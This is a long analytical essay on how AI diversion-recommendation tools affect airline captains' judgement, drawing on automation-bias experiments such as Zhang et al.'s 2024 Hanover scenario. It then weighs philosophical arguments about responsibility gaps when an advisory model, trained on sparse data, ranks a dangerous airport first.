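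A captain is not accountable to a program for rejecting its advice, even if the advice later proves good. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues against Raz that the prospect of doing better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for giving that person authority. A brilliant investor has no right to order strangers to buy shares, even if they would get richer by complying. Likewise, a program's accuracy may make its advice unwise to ignore, but it does not give the program or its manufacturer a right to obedience. The captain is accountable to others, including the airline, the authorities and the people on board, whose safety the advice is meant to protect.

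How strongly a captain must justify rejecting a machine's advice depends on the kind of advice, and the burden is heavy for TCAS. The BFU quotes FAA guidance under which a crew that does not respond to a resolution advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". The crew needs to show that complying would have been dangerous or, under that guidance, that it had the other aircraft definitely in sight and could keep clear of it. For a diversion recommendation, it should be enough to explain afterwards what the crew knew and why they preferred another airport.

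The outcome is a poor guide to the quality of that explanation, and an airline that judged captains by results would sometimes punish sound decisions and praise careless ones. In the example of the closed hospital unit, a captain who rejects the program for an excellent reason will still be wrong one time in five. A captain who overrules it on a whim in an ordinary disagreement will be right almost one time in three.

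Captains who follow bad advice should have to explain themselves too. If airlines questioned only those who rejected a recommendation, following it would become the safer choice for a pilot's career, even when it was worse for the flight. The European Cockpit Association warns that fear of legal consequences may already stop pilots from taking necessary action in ambiguous situations. Asking captains for a sentence or two of explanation after every diversion, whether or not they chose the recommended airport, would remove much of the pressure to follow recommendations. These explanations would also gradually show how often the program and its users are right.

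## How AI recommendations change pilots' judgement

Seeing a program's ranking of airports may change how a captain judges them. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself. Psychologists began measuring it among pilots in the 1990s, in studies of warning systems and electronic checklists that did not use AI. An experiment published in 2024 tested an aid much more like the program on the medical flight.

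### The experiments of the 1990s

In an early simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots handled an engine fire with either a paper checklist or an automated one that wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the healthy engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper one.

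Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes later trials in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the pilots received a reminder that five other indicators could reveal an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

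Pilots make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, such as shutting down a healthy engine, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment on both kinds of error with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

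Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screen.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so on average the students' own monitoring added almost nothing. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds, though this is a correlation and the errors may have come first.

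A second crew member did not reduce errors in another of Skitka's experiments, where 48 pairs of students made as many as 48 students working alone. The student copilots had no training in crew resource management and were doing multiplication problems at the same time, so they did not represent first officers well. However, Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study also found the bias in two-person crews of real pilots. Experience does not reliably protect pilots either. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in a 1998 study by Mosier's team, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

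### A diversion aid with a blind spot

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot sat alone at a computer simulation of an Airbus A320, with a diversion aid on a tablet. Every version of the aid had a map and a table of nearby airports, showing the runways, the weather, the flying time and the fuel that would remain. Eight pilots used each version:

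- **No AI:** the map and table alone, available once the emergency began.
- **Recommendations:** after the emergency began, the aid ranked the airports, recommended up to three and coloured unmet criteria yellow or red.
- **Continuous hints:** throughout the flight, the aid coloured possible problems, such as a wet runway, but never recommended an airport.
- **Both:** hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

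All the pilots flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed on the climb out of Geneva. The aid ranked Paris Charles de Gaulle first, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the aid ranked Casablanca first. The researchers expected pilots to resist this recommendation, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots without AI also chose it, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer, so pilots' agreement with the aid doesn't prove that it influenced them.

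The third scenario tested for overreliance. About an hour before the end of a flight from Egypt, a power failure closed the destination, Hamburg. The aid ranked Hanover first because it was the usual alternate for Hamburg and had good ground connections for the passengers. All other flights to Hamburg also had to divert, but the aid did not factor in traffic. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid used only the information in the table, and any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room. They counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

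| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover | Average time saved in the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to overrely as pilots without AI. Zhang and colleagues compared the groups with a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The p-value was 0.02, meaning that if the recommendations made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would appear about 2% of the time. The size of the effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 39 times the risk). The risk was four times as high with continuous hints (0.56 to 28, p = 0.14) and three times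 as high with recommendations and hints together (0.39 to 23, p = 0.28), but neither increase was statistically significant.

The team made three comparisons with the no-AI group, and strictly correcting for that would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Even the result for recommendations narrowly misses this threshold. The figures also do not establish that adding hints to recommendations reduces overreliance, since comparing six of eight with three of eight in a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.3. The result for recommendations fits the older experiments and deserves to be taken seriously, but the ranking of the three AI versions is only suggestive.

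Seven pilots without AI avoided Hanover, but two of them preferred Berlin for other reasons and never mentioned traffic, so avoiding Hanover did not always mean a pilot had noticed the problem. The group with both kinds of support did as well as the group with no AI on the stricter measure of how many pilots mentioned traffic.

### Decision times and pilots' opinions

In the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than with the plain table. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for hints and for the combination, but not for recommendations alone (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.073). In the airport closure, which was not urgent, decision times did not differ significantly between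 versions.

Pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than pilots given hints in any scenario, although speed is the obvious argument for recommendations. They had to check the recommendation, which used up the time the ranking had saved. One pilot who worked without AI predicted that people would question the computer, want to decide for themselves and take ages to reconcile the two.

Seventeen pilots found the recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot described the danger of recommendations as a quick "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Everyone accepted the coloured hints, but 30 of the 32 said the most useful part was having all the information in one place, which the version without AI also provided. Pilots who asked for explanations mostly wanted to know what the aid had taken into account.

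The study has other limits besides its small groups. Only two of the 32 pilots were captains, and the median age was 31. Each pilot worked alone, without a first officer who might have asked about traffic. Pilots who asked about the airline's preferences learned that these also favoured Hanover, along with Berlin and Düsseldorf. The aid had given acceptable advice in the first two scenarios, so the pilots had reason to trust it by the third. The researchers intended this, since a real aid would usually be right. They tested only one kind of mistake.

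The aid calculated a weighted sum of scores for each airport, using a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand instead of a machine-learning model. They argue that a formula with so many criteria is as hard for a pilot to follow as a neural network. A learned model could easily ignore traffic too. For *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026) trained three kinds of model on a survey in which 46 participants ranked airports in 12 scenarios. The models picked the airport favoured in the survey in 78% to 86% of test cases. But the survey described each airport by seven factors, such as crosswind and remaining fuel, that did not include traffic. A model trained on these data could therefore match the survey in every test case and still send every pilot to Hanover.

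### Reasoning forward and backward

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to the direction in which the pilots reasoned. Pilots who reason forward, as FOR-DEC prescribes, start from the situation, work out the options and then choose an airport, while those who reason backward start from a recommended airport and look for reasons to reject it.

In the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations started from the recommended airports, while six of the eight with hints came up with their own options. In the medical emergency, several pilots with hints had already chosen Casablanca during normal flight, in case something urgent happened. Six of the eight pilots with both kinds of support used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind, compared with two of the eight with recommendations alone. These counts are based on what the pilots said aloud, so they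 may miss reasoning the pilots didn't voice.

A pilot who reasons backward from a recommended airport can still check its runway, weather and fuel thoroughly and find nothing wrong. But this kind of check works best on problems that appear on the screen. The table had no column for traffic, so a pilot inspecting Hanover would see no problem there. The pilot had to ask where all the other aircraft for Hamburg were going, and that question comes more naturally from thinking about the closure than from inspecting Hanover. The two pilots in the recommendations group who avoided Hanover had both set the recommendations aside and thought for themselves first.

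This makes the Hanover error different from those of the 1990s. Skitka's students had the correct reading in front of them and only needed to look at it. A captain trained to compare a program's advice with the instruments would be well prepared for the earlier kind of error, but would still have missed the traffic.

Hints can also mislead pilots, steering them towards an airport even when the display never recommends one. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, which the pilots knew was harmless, but the aid coloured the entry red. Pilots without the colouring mentioned the wet runway briefly or ignored it. Several pilots with AI found the red hard to disregard, and one admitted looking at Hanover because of it.

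### Other studies from 2025 and 2026

In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar aid with seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion A320 simulator. The flaps jammed after take-off in bad weather, and an app ranked the possible airports by distance, remaining fuel, spare runway length and crosswind. These pilots were far more experienced than Zhang's, averaging 14,740 flying hours, and half were captains. They liked the app and reported a very low workload of 7.4 out of 100. But no crew flew without the app and the researchers planted no bad advice, so the study neither supports nor contradicts Zhang's result, and the pilots' approval doesn't show that they would reject a bad recommendation.

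*Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared a more transparent display with a less transparent one for another DLR adviser. The more transparent display helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate, though it did not necessarily make them trust the system more. This is encouraging, but pilots who judge their trust well may still miss a particular error. DLR also examined how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it, in its AIR-DA trial with 21 commercial pilots. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a language-model adviser for a flight simulator, whose recommendations professional pilots assessed for relevance.

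Evidence from other fields is mixed. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged teaching situations, some with AI suggestions. When the AI gave only a wrong answer, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public about 76%, so expertise helped only a little. Both groups did better on these questions without a suggestion. By contrast, people reviewing legal cases in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the AI's mistakes, and gained more from its good advice than they lost by following its bad advice.

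People can also trust machines too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found underreliance more common than overreliance, though this depended heavily on context. Zhang's airport closure scenario could not reveal underreliance, because the aid's first choice was the one pilots should have avoided.

### Remedies and what they cost in time

Several of Zhang's pilots suggested that the aid should withhold its recommendation until the pilot has reached a decision, much as captains hold back their own view in crew resource management. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance in earlier experiments, mostly on simple tasks with lay people. However, users dislike it and get no help while they are thinking. The captain of the medical flight could take a minute or two to form a first view without much harm, but that delay could be fatal with a fire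 on board.

People who form a view first may still abandon it when they should keep it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts gave up their own judgement for the AI's. The change made 38 of these estimates worse and 29 better. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

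A fixed delay before the recommendation appears has a similar effect, but the pilot cannot skip it by thinking quickly. A designer could switch the delay off for the most urgent emergencies, but pilots would then get instant recommendations when they have the least time to question them.

Editable criteria let pilots challenge a program's recommendations. Zhang's pilots could relax a limit they considered too strict and see how the ranking changed. One pilot tried to make the ranking favour his preferred airport, failed, and reconsidered. Others succeeded and took the new ranking as confirmation. This is a mistake, because a ranking that favours a pilot's choice only after the pilot has changed the criteria is not a second opinion. Editing also takes time and cannot add a factor that the program lacks. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a European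 project that is developing a diversion assistant with which crews can negotiate in a similar way.

Continuous support lets pilots do much of their thinking in a quieter part of the flight, so it may save time in the emergency. However, it takes some of the crew's attention during cruise, and its benefit depends on how well the preparation fits the event. Pilots who had prepared for an urgent landing could use their plan after the heart attack. Their plans were of little use when Hamburg closed, because they then needed an airport near the destination rather than the nearest one. Handling the failed engine also took several minutes, and the aircraft had flown farther by then.

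Training takes up no time in flight. Skitka gave one group of students ordinary instructions, told a second group that they must verify the aid's instructions, and taught a third about errors of omission and commission. The first group followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's training made a reliable difference, and it did not reduce errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect.

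It is less clear whether making pilots answerable for their decisions also helps. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect, although those who *felt* accountable checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found the same link with felt accountability among students and commercial pilots. In later work, Skitka's team reduced students' errors by holding the students accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Reminding professional pilots may have changed little because they already know that they are answerable for a flight.

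Jovchevski and colleagues propose displays that discourage users from accepting recommendations too easily. A "reflection machine" prompts users to think critically about their decision, and a "defeater" warns that a particular output may be unreliable. They recommend these tools for tasks without severe time pressure. A defeater on Zhang's aid might have read "Traffic diverting from Hamburg not considered". The pilots had heard before the first scenario that the aid considered only what was in the table, but most of those with recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A specific warning next to Hanover would have been more likely to work, and would have taken seconds to read. But designers can write such warnings only for omissions they have thought of.

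When a crew has some time to decide on a diversion, the best-supported approach is to give them a clear overview during the flight, let them name a preferred airport, and only then show the recommendation. In an emergency that leaves no time for this, designers may reasonably show the recommendation at once, if they have tested it much more thoroughly for that kind of emergency.

### Whether accepting a suggestion is a decision

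In law, a captain who accepts a recommendation has made the decision. The moral question is harder, because choosing Hanover normally involves having some reason to prefer it to Berlin. A pilot who accepts the program's first choice without comparing the two may have only one reason, that the program is usually right. This can be a good reason, but the pilot has then decided to trust the program. The pilot can defend that decision by citing the program's record and the absence of any warning sign, but cannot explain why Hanover was better than Berlin.

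Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways such trust goes wrong. In weak automation bias, the user follows the machine without checking accessible evidence against it, as a pilot would by shutting down the engine without looking at the other fire indicators. In strong automation bias, the user has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway, as a pilot would by shutting down the engine after seeing that those indicators were normal.

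They regard the weak form as negligence when the stakes are high, because the pilot should have looked for evidence against the recommendation. They consider the strong form, in which the pilot sees such evidence but follows the recommendation anyway, a failure to exercise judgement. People keep a human in charge of life-and-death decisions so that someone will be willing to challenge the machine's output. A pilot who defers because the AI is usually right has not addressed the evidence that it may be wrong this time.

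Jovchevski and colleagues' argument is persuasive when the pilot knows why the program is likely to be wrong in the case at hand. In their example, a loan officer accepts a program's high-risk rating of an applicant with an irregular income, despite knowing that its data include too few people with such incomes. The argument is weaker when the pilot merely disagrees with a program that has a better record. They accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it reliably outperforms people on something people cannot check. But they also identify excessive trust partly by whether the resulting decisions were wrong. By that test, 38 of the pathologists' 67 changes of mind show bias and 29 do not, even if the pathologists had the same grounds for all of them. Whether a pilot trusted a program too much should depend on what the pilot could have known at the time.

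### When a predictable bias excuses the pilot

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, some errors are not automation bias. A pilot has not been negligent if the workload was unreasonable or if finding the contrary evidence would have been unreasonably difficult. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise it with proper effort.

Five of Zhang's eight pilots without AI thought of the traffic, which suggests that an ordinary pilot could notice the problem, and nobody was short of time. Some criticism of the pilots who missed it is therefore fair. But the pilots with recommendations had similar training, and there is no reason to think they were less careful. Most of them would probably have avoided Hanover if they had seen only the plain table. It makes little sense to blame one user heavily for a mistake that a display leads most competent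 users to make.

Even when a bias is predictable, a pilot may not notice it at the time. We blame drivers who fall asleep at the wheel because they can usually feel that they are tired and could have stopped, but a pilot influenced by a ranking may feel only that Hanover looks like a good airport. Training reduced the students' errors by only about a third, so an airline cannot reasonably demand that pilots be immune to the bias, only that they take the precautions they have learned, such as forming their own view before looking at the ranking when there is time. A pilot who skips these precautions without a good reason is more to blame than one who takes them and still makes the mistake.

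The designer's responsibility grows as automation bias becomes better known. Interfaces contribute to this bias even among highly trained pilots, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research showing that the bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. A manufacturer that chooses to rank airports therefore needs evidence that the ranking improves decisions enough to justify the extra errors. It should also test the ranking with advice that is wrong in ways the display does not reveal. If the manufacturer knows that the program ignores traffic and does not tell the crew when this matters, it bears much of the responsibility for a predictable mistake.

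The airline shares this responsibility, because it selects the program, trains the crews and decides how to treat pilots who disagree with the program. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions, even though many of them did not consider it especially reliable. Pilots who follow a program for that reason are responding sensibly to a bad incentive, not showing bias, and better training in human error would not remove the incentive.

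None of this reduces the captain's duty to the passengers, but it does change how much blame the captain deserves for failing in that duty. A captain who reads a clear warning about traffic, has an hour's fuel to spare and goes to Hanover without asking has little excuse. If the warning is missing and there is smoke in the cabin, the captain may deserve no blame for the same choice.

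## Whether AI involvement can leave nobody responsible

If a captain deserves no blame for following a bad recommendation, someone else may, such as a manufacturer that knew its program ignored traffic but didn't warn anyone. But the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator may all have been careful too. Some philosophers argue that in such cases AI will cause harms that nobody is responsible for, although it seems that somebody should be. They call this a responsibility gap.

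Suppose an airliner with a hydraulic fault has to land soon. Its diversion program, a machine-learning model trained on thousands of past landings, ranks a valley airport first and a coastal airport, 12 minutes farther away, second. The manufacturer stopped training the model before the regulator approved it, and the model has not changed since. The crew check the runway, the reported wind and the fuel, find no reason to avoid the valley airport, and go there. Just before touchdown, the aircraft hits violent turbulence from a nearby ridge and lands hard, injuring nine passengers. Investigators find that the wind that day came from an unusual direction. The training data included hardly any landings in such a wind, so the model had rated the airport as much safer than it was. No chart or forecast mentioned the turbulence.

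### Control and knowledge

Traditional accounts set two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person could choose freely between real alternatives, so a pilot who suddenly loses consciousness fails it. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew the relevant facts or was at fault for not knowing them. A pilot whose altimeter gives a false reading, with no sign of a fault, does not meet this condition.

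We accept that some harms happen without anyone meeting both conditions. Andreas Matthias introduced the problem for learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) defines a responsibility gap by three conditions: an agent that can decide and act but cannot be responsible does something, nobody is responsible for what it did, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

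The valley landing only partly fits this definition. The captain chose the airport, so any gap in responsibility must concern the program's ranking. Suppose a dispatcher, rather than the program, had recommended the valley airport after years of seeing flights land there safely. We would hardly blame the dispatcher for not knowing about a very rare wind, but we would expect an explanation of the advice. Replacing the dispatcher with a program has therefore removed someone who could have explained the advice, though not anyone who would have been to blame.

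### Matthias's argument

For ordinary machines, Matthias argues, the operating manual settles who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, so a user who follows it has control and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, unless the candle exploded. Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement, because no manual can describe everything they will do. His argument has four steps:

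1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. The people who make and use learning machines cannot fully predict or control what the machines do.
3. The machines cannot be responsible either.
4. Nobody can therefore fairly be held responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias takes the third step for granted and spends most of the paper on the claim about prediction. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, so engineers can test how it behaves but cannot read off what it has or hasn't learned. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are unavoidable and test results soon go out of date.

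One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap in responsibility. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) raises the same problem for autonomous weapons and asks whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible for a war crime.

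### What freezing the model changes

The lift system changed after it left the factory, which gives its manufacturer an excuse that the maker of a frozen model does not have. The diversion model on the aircraft is the one the manufacturer tested and the regulator approved, and nothing that pilots or passengers did has altered it. If it has no random element, it gives the same ranking whenever it receives the same data, so investigators can run the data from the accident flight through it again.

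The model is still opaque, however, and testing can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in one diversion out of 100,000. A manufacturer that tests it on 100,000 randomly chosen cases has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, since (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37. With 300,000 cases, the chance falls to 5%. These figures hold only if the test cases resemble real flights. If the manufacturer drew them from the same records as the training data, the tests, like the training data, would include hardly any landings in the dangerous wind and could easily miss the fault.

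Freezing the model therefore weakens Matthias's argument considerably but does not defeat it. The manufacturer can no longer claim that nobody could have predicted the ranking, only that it did not test this case. Whether that is a good excuse depends on how much testing was reasonable. Freezing also creates a new duty, because somebody has to notice when changes in the world make the model's ratings out of date. A new building near the runway, for example, might disturb the wind.

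Another of Matthias's examples is closer to the case of a frozen model. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without a senior pathologist. Its programmer has done everything possible to keep it from missing a cancer, which also produces more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to hold the programmer responsible for the false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. He notes that an expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but nobody would need the program if an expert were available.

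An airliner does have experts on board, but Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. The valley landing partly supports this. The crew could check the wind speed against the aircraft's limits, but not the model's estimate of the danger, which came from thousands of landings they had never seen.

### Control over a risk

Matthias dismisses statistics as an answer to the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not guarantee that a particular lift will work. Himmelreich's work suggests that Matthias dismisses them too quickly. In Himmelreich's example, a commander sends out an autonomous drone, which mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. The commander does not control the bombing but does control whether to risk it, and Himmelreich argues that this is enough control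 to help make the commander responsible.

He defines a person as controlling an outcome if there is an order they can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur otherwise. By this test, the captain controlled whether the aircraft landed in the valley and whether the passengers faced the risk of that landing, but not whether anyone was injured, because most landings there end safely.

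Himmelreich limits his claim to choices in which one option carries a risk of harm and the other does not. The captain of an aircraft with a hydraulic fault has no risk-free option, so the argument fits the captain less well than the drone's commander. It fits the manufacturer and the airline somewhat better, since they could have chosen not to sell or use the program. But that choice also carried risk, because crews without the program would have made mistakes of their own.

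The control condition therefore gives little support for a responsibility gap on this flight. The captain controlled the choice of airport, the airline controlled whether its crews used the program, and the manufacturer controlled the data and the tests. None of them knew of the danger, but knowledge is a condition that Himmelreich deliberately sets aside. Ignorance excuses people from blame only if they took reasonable care to find out. Whether anyone is to blame for the injuries therefore depends on how well each party did its job, and the fact that the model learned from data does not settle it.

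People do not fully understand or control their own decisions either, so captains would be responsible for very little if they had to fully understand the causes of their choices. Vallor and Vierkant's *Find the Gap* (2024) calls the two conditions a "red herring" in debates about AI, because cognitive science shows that individual humans have similar trouble meeting them. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that military commanders' decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that the real ethical problem with AI is that its behaviour is not predictable enough.

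### Whether gaps exist and whether they matter

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, nobody is responsible and it is a mistake to demand someone to blame.

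This seems right about blame once all the facts are known. But the injured passengers don't have all the facts yet. Because they know that people built, approved, bought and followed the program, they can reasonably ask whether any of those people did their work badly, even if the answer turns out to be no.

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but doubts that they should worry us much. Champagne (2025) describes this view in order to criticise it in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*. According to Königs, a machine's unpredictability does not excuse an engineer who could have done more to foresee and limit the harm. He argues that a gap can plausibly arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, so people still have a reason to be careful and gaps would not make them reckless.

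Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is, but this doesn't show how bad a gap is or what anyone should do about it. He adds that the makers of a truly autonomous machine cannot foresee or limit what it does, because its decisions have no causal link to them. This argument does not apply to the diversion program. The autonomy he has in mind resembles free will, and he accepts that a machine lacks it if the manufacturer had some input into the particular act. The manufacturer of a frozen model chose the data, the training method and the version that went on sale, so the valley landing involves no gap by this standard.

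Königs has the stronger argument, but it assumes that we can tell careful people from careless ones. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, raise this problem in reply to Simpson and Müller, two philosophers who compare AI to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses when nobody is to blame, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that the standards of care for AI are still in dispute, unlike those for bridges. EASA's first general rules on AI were still a proposal in the autumn of 2026, so it would be hard to say whether a manufacturer that had tested its model on 100,000 cases had done enough.

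Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some responsibility gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and a person must sacrifice one. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will wrong somebody either way. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. A machine could make such a choice without feeling guilt, but this relieves people of the burden only if they do not then insist on holding someone responsible. Danaher claims only that delegating such choices is sometimes worthwhile, and he accepts that some autonomous systems make the burden worse.

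The medical flight in the earlier example may involve a tragic choice, since the captain must weigh one passenger's chances against a risk to everyone else. But a program that only gives advice leaves the choice, and the guilt, with the captain. It could add to the captain's guilt if he or she rejects the advice and the patient then dies. Danaher's benefit would arise only if the system made the decision itself. That benefit would not apply to the valley landing, where no obligations conflicted and a better model would have ranked the coastal airport first.

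### Four kinds of gap

Matthias mostly treats responsibility as a single thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, which have different causes and can occur separately. They use "culpability" to mean blameworthiness for wrongdoing.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise from the valley landing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and nobody knew about the wind |
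| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | The captain cannot say why the program preferred the valley airport |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | The regulator relied on test results that the manufacturer keeps secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Each organisation assumes that another has checked for unusual winds |

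The gap in moral accountability is the most likely of the four. Even the manufacturer's engineers might need weeks of testing to find out why the model rated the valley airport so highly. Some causes of this gap are not technical. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies often hide how their products work to protect trade secrets, even when their own engineers understand them.

Public accountability applies to bodies that exercise public power, so on this flight it concerns the regulator more than a privately owned airline. The regulator could explain its approval if it had examined the evidence itself, but if it had largely accepted the manufacturer's conclusions, its officials would face public questions they could not answer themselves.

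A gap in active responsibility exists before anyone is hurt and can cause the accident. Some people do not recognise their duty, such as a manager who thinks unusual winds are the pilots' problem. Others recognise it but cannot act on it, such as a tester who wants another month but is under pressure to approve the release. If four organisations ran independent checks, each with a 50% chance of finding a fault in the model, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. If each relied on the others and checked less thoroughly, and its chance of finding the fault fell to 20%, all four would miss it about 41% of the time.

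Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that gaps in responsibility can arise without machines that learn. The contradictory rules that pilots had for TCAS before the Überlingen collision support this point, since TCAS is not AI. As a remedy, they propose designing whole organisations, not only machines, for meaningful human control, so that systems respond to human reasons and people can answer for what the systems do.

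*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual notion of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control would help in analysing the valley landing, where the people involved had a good deal of control but too little knowledge.

### Many hands

Dozens of people contributed to the valley landing. Engineers selected the training data, testers chose the cases, managers set the release date, officials approved the model, the airline bought it and trained its crews, and two pilots followed the model's advice. When a harm results from many small contributions, it can be hard to find anyone whose own part was serious enough to deserve blame, a difficulty political theorists call the problem of many hands.

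Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that AI makes too many people responsible. He understands responsibility as answerability, which is close to accountability. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault.

Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling for the driver to call it bad luck and walk away. The parents are entitled to hear what happened and that the driver had taken care. A short answer may be enough, or sometimes an apology. Kiener distinguishes this duty to answer from strict liability in law, which concerns punishment or compensation.

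On this account, people share answerability, but adding more contributors does not divide it into smaller shares, because the presence of others excuses nobody. Kiener describes a crash involving a self-driving car. The software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up, and the owner has fitted tyres with poor grip on wet roads. Neither the software error nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but the developer and the owner must both answer for it. Someone who contributed little may have a weaker obligation to answer, but still has one.

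Kiener's account does not, however, make people answerable for harm they did not contribute to. Suppose the dispatcher would also have recommended the valley airport, but the captain never asked. The dispatcher's opinion did not contribute to the accident, so on this account the dispatcher is not answerable for the injuries.

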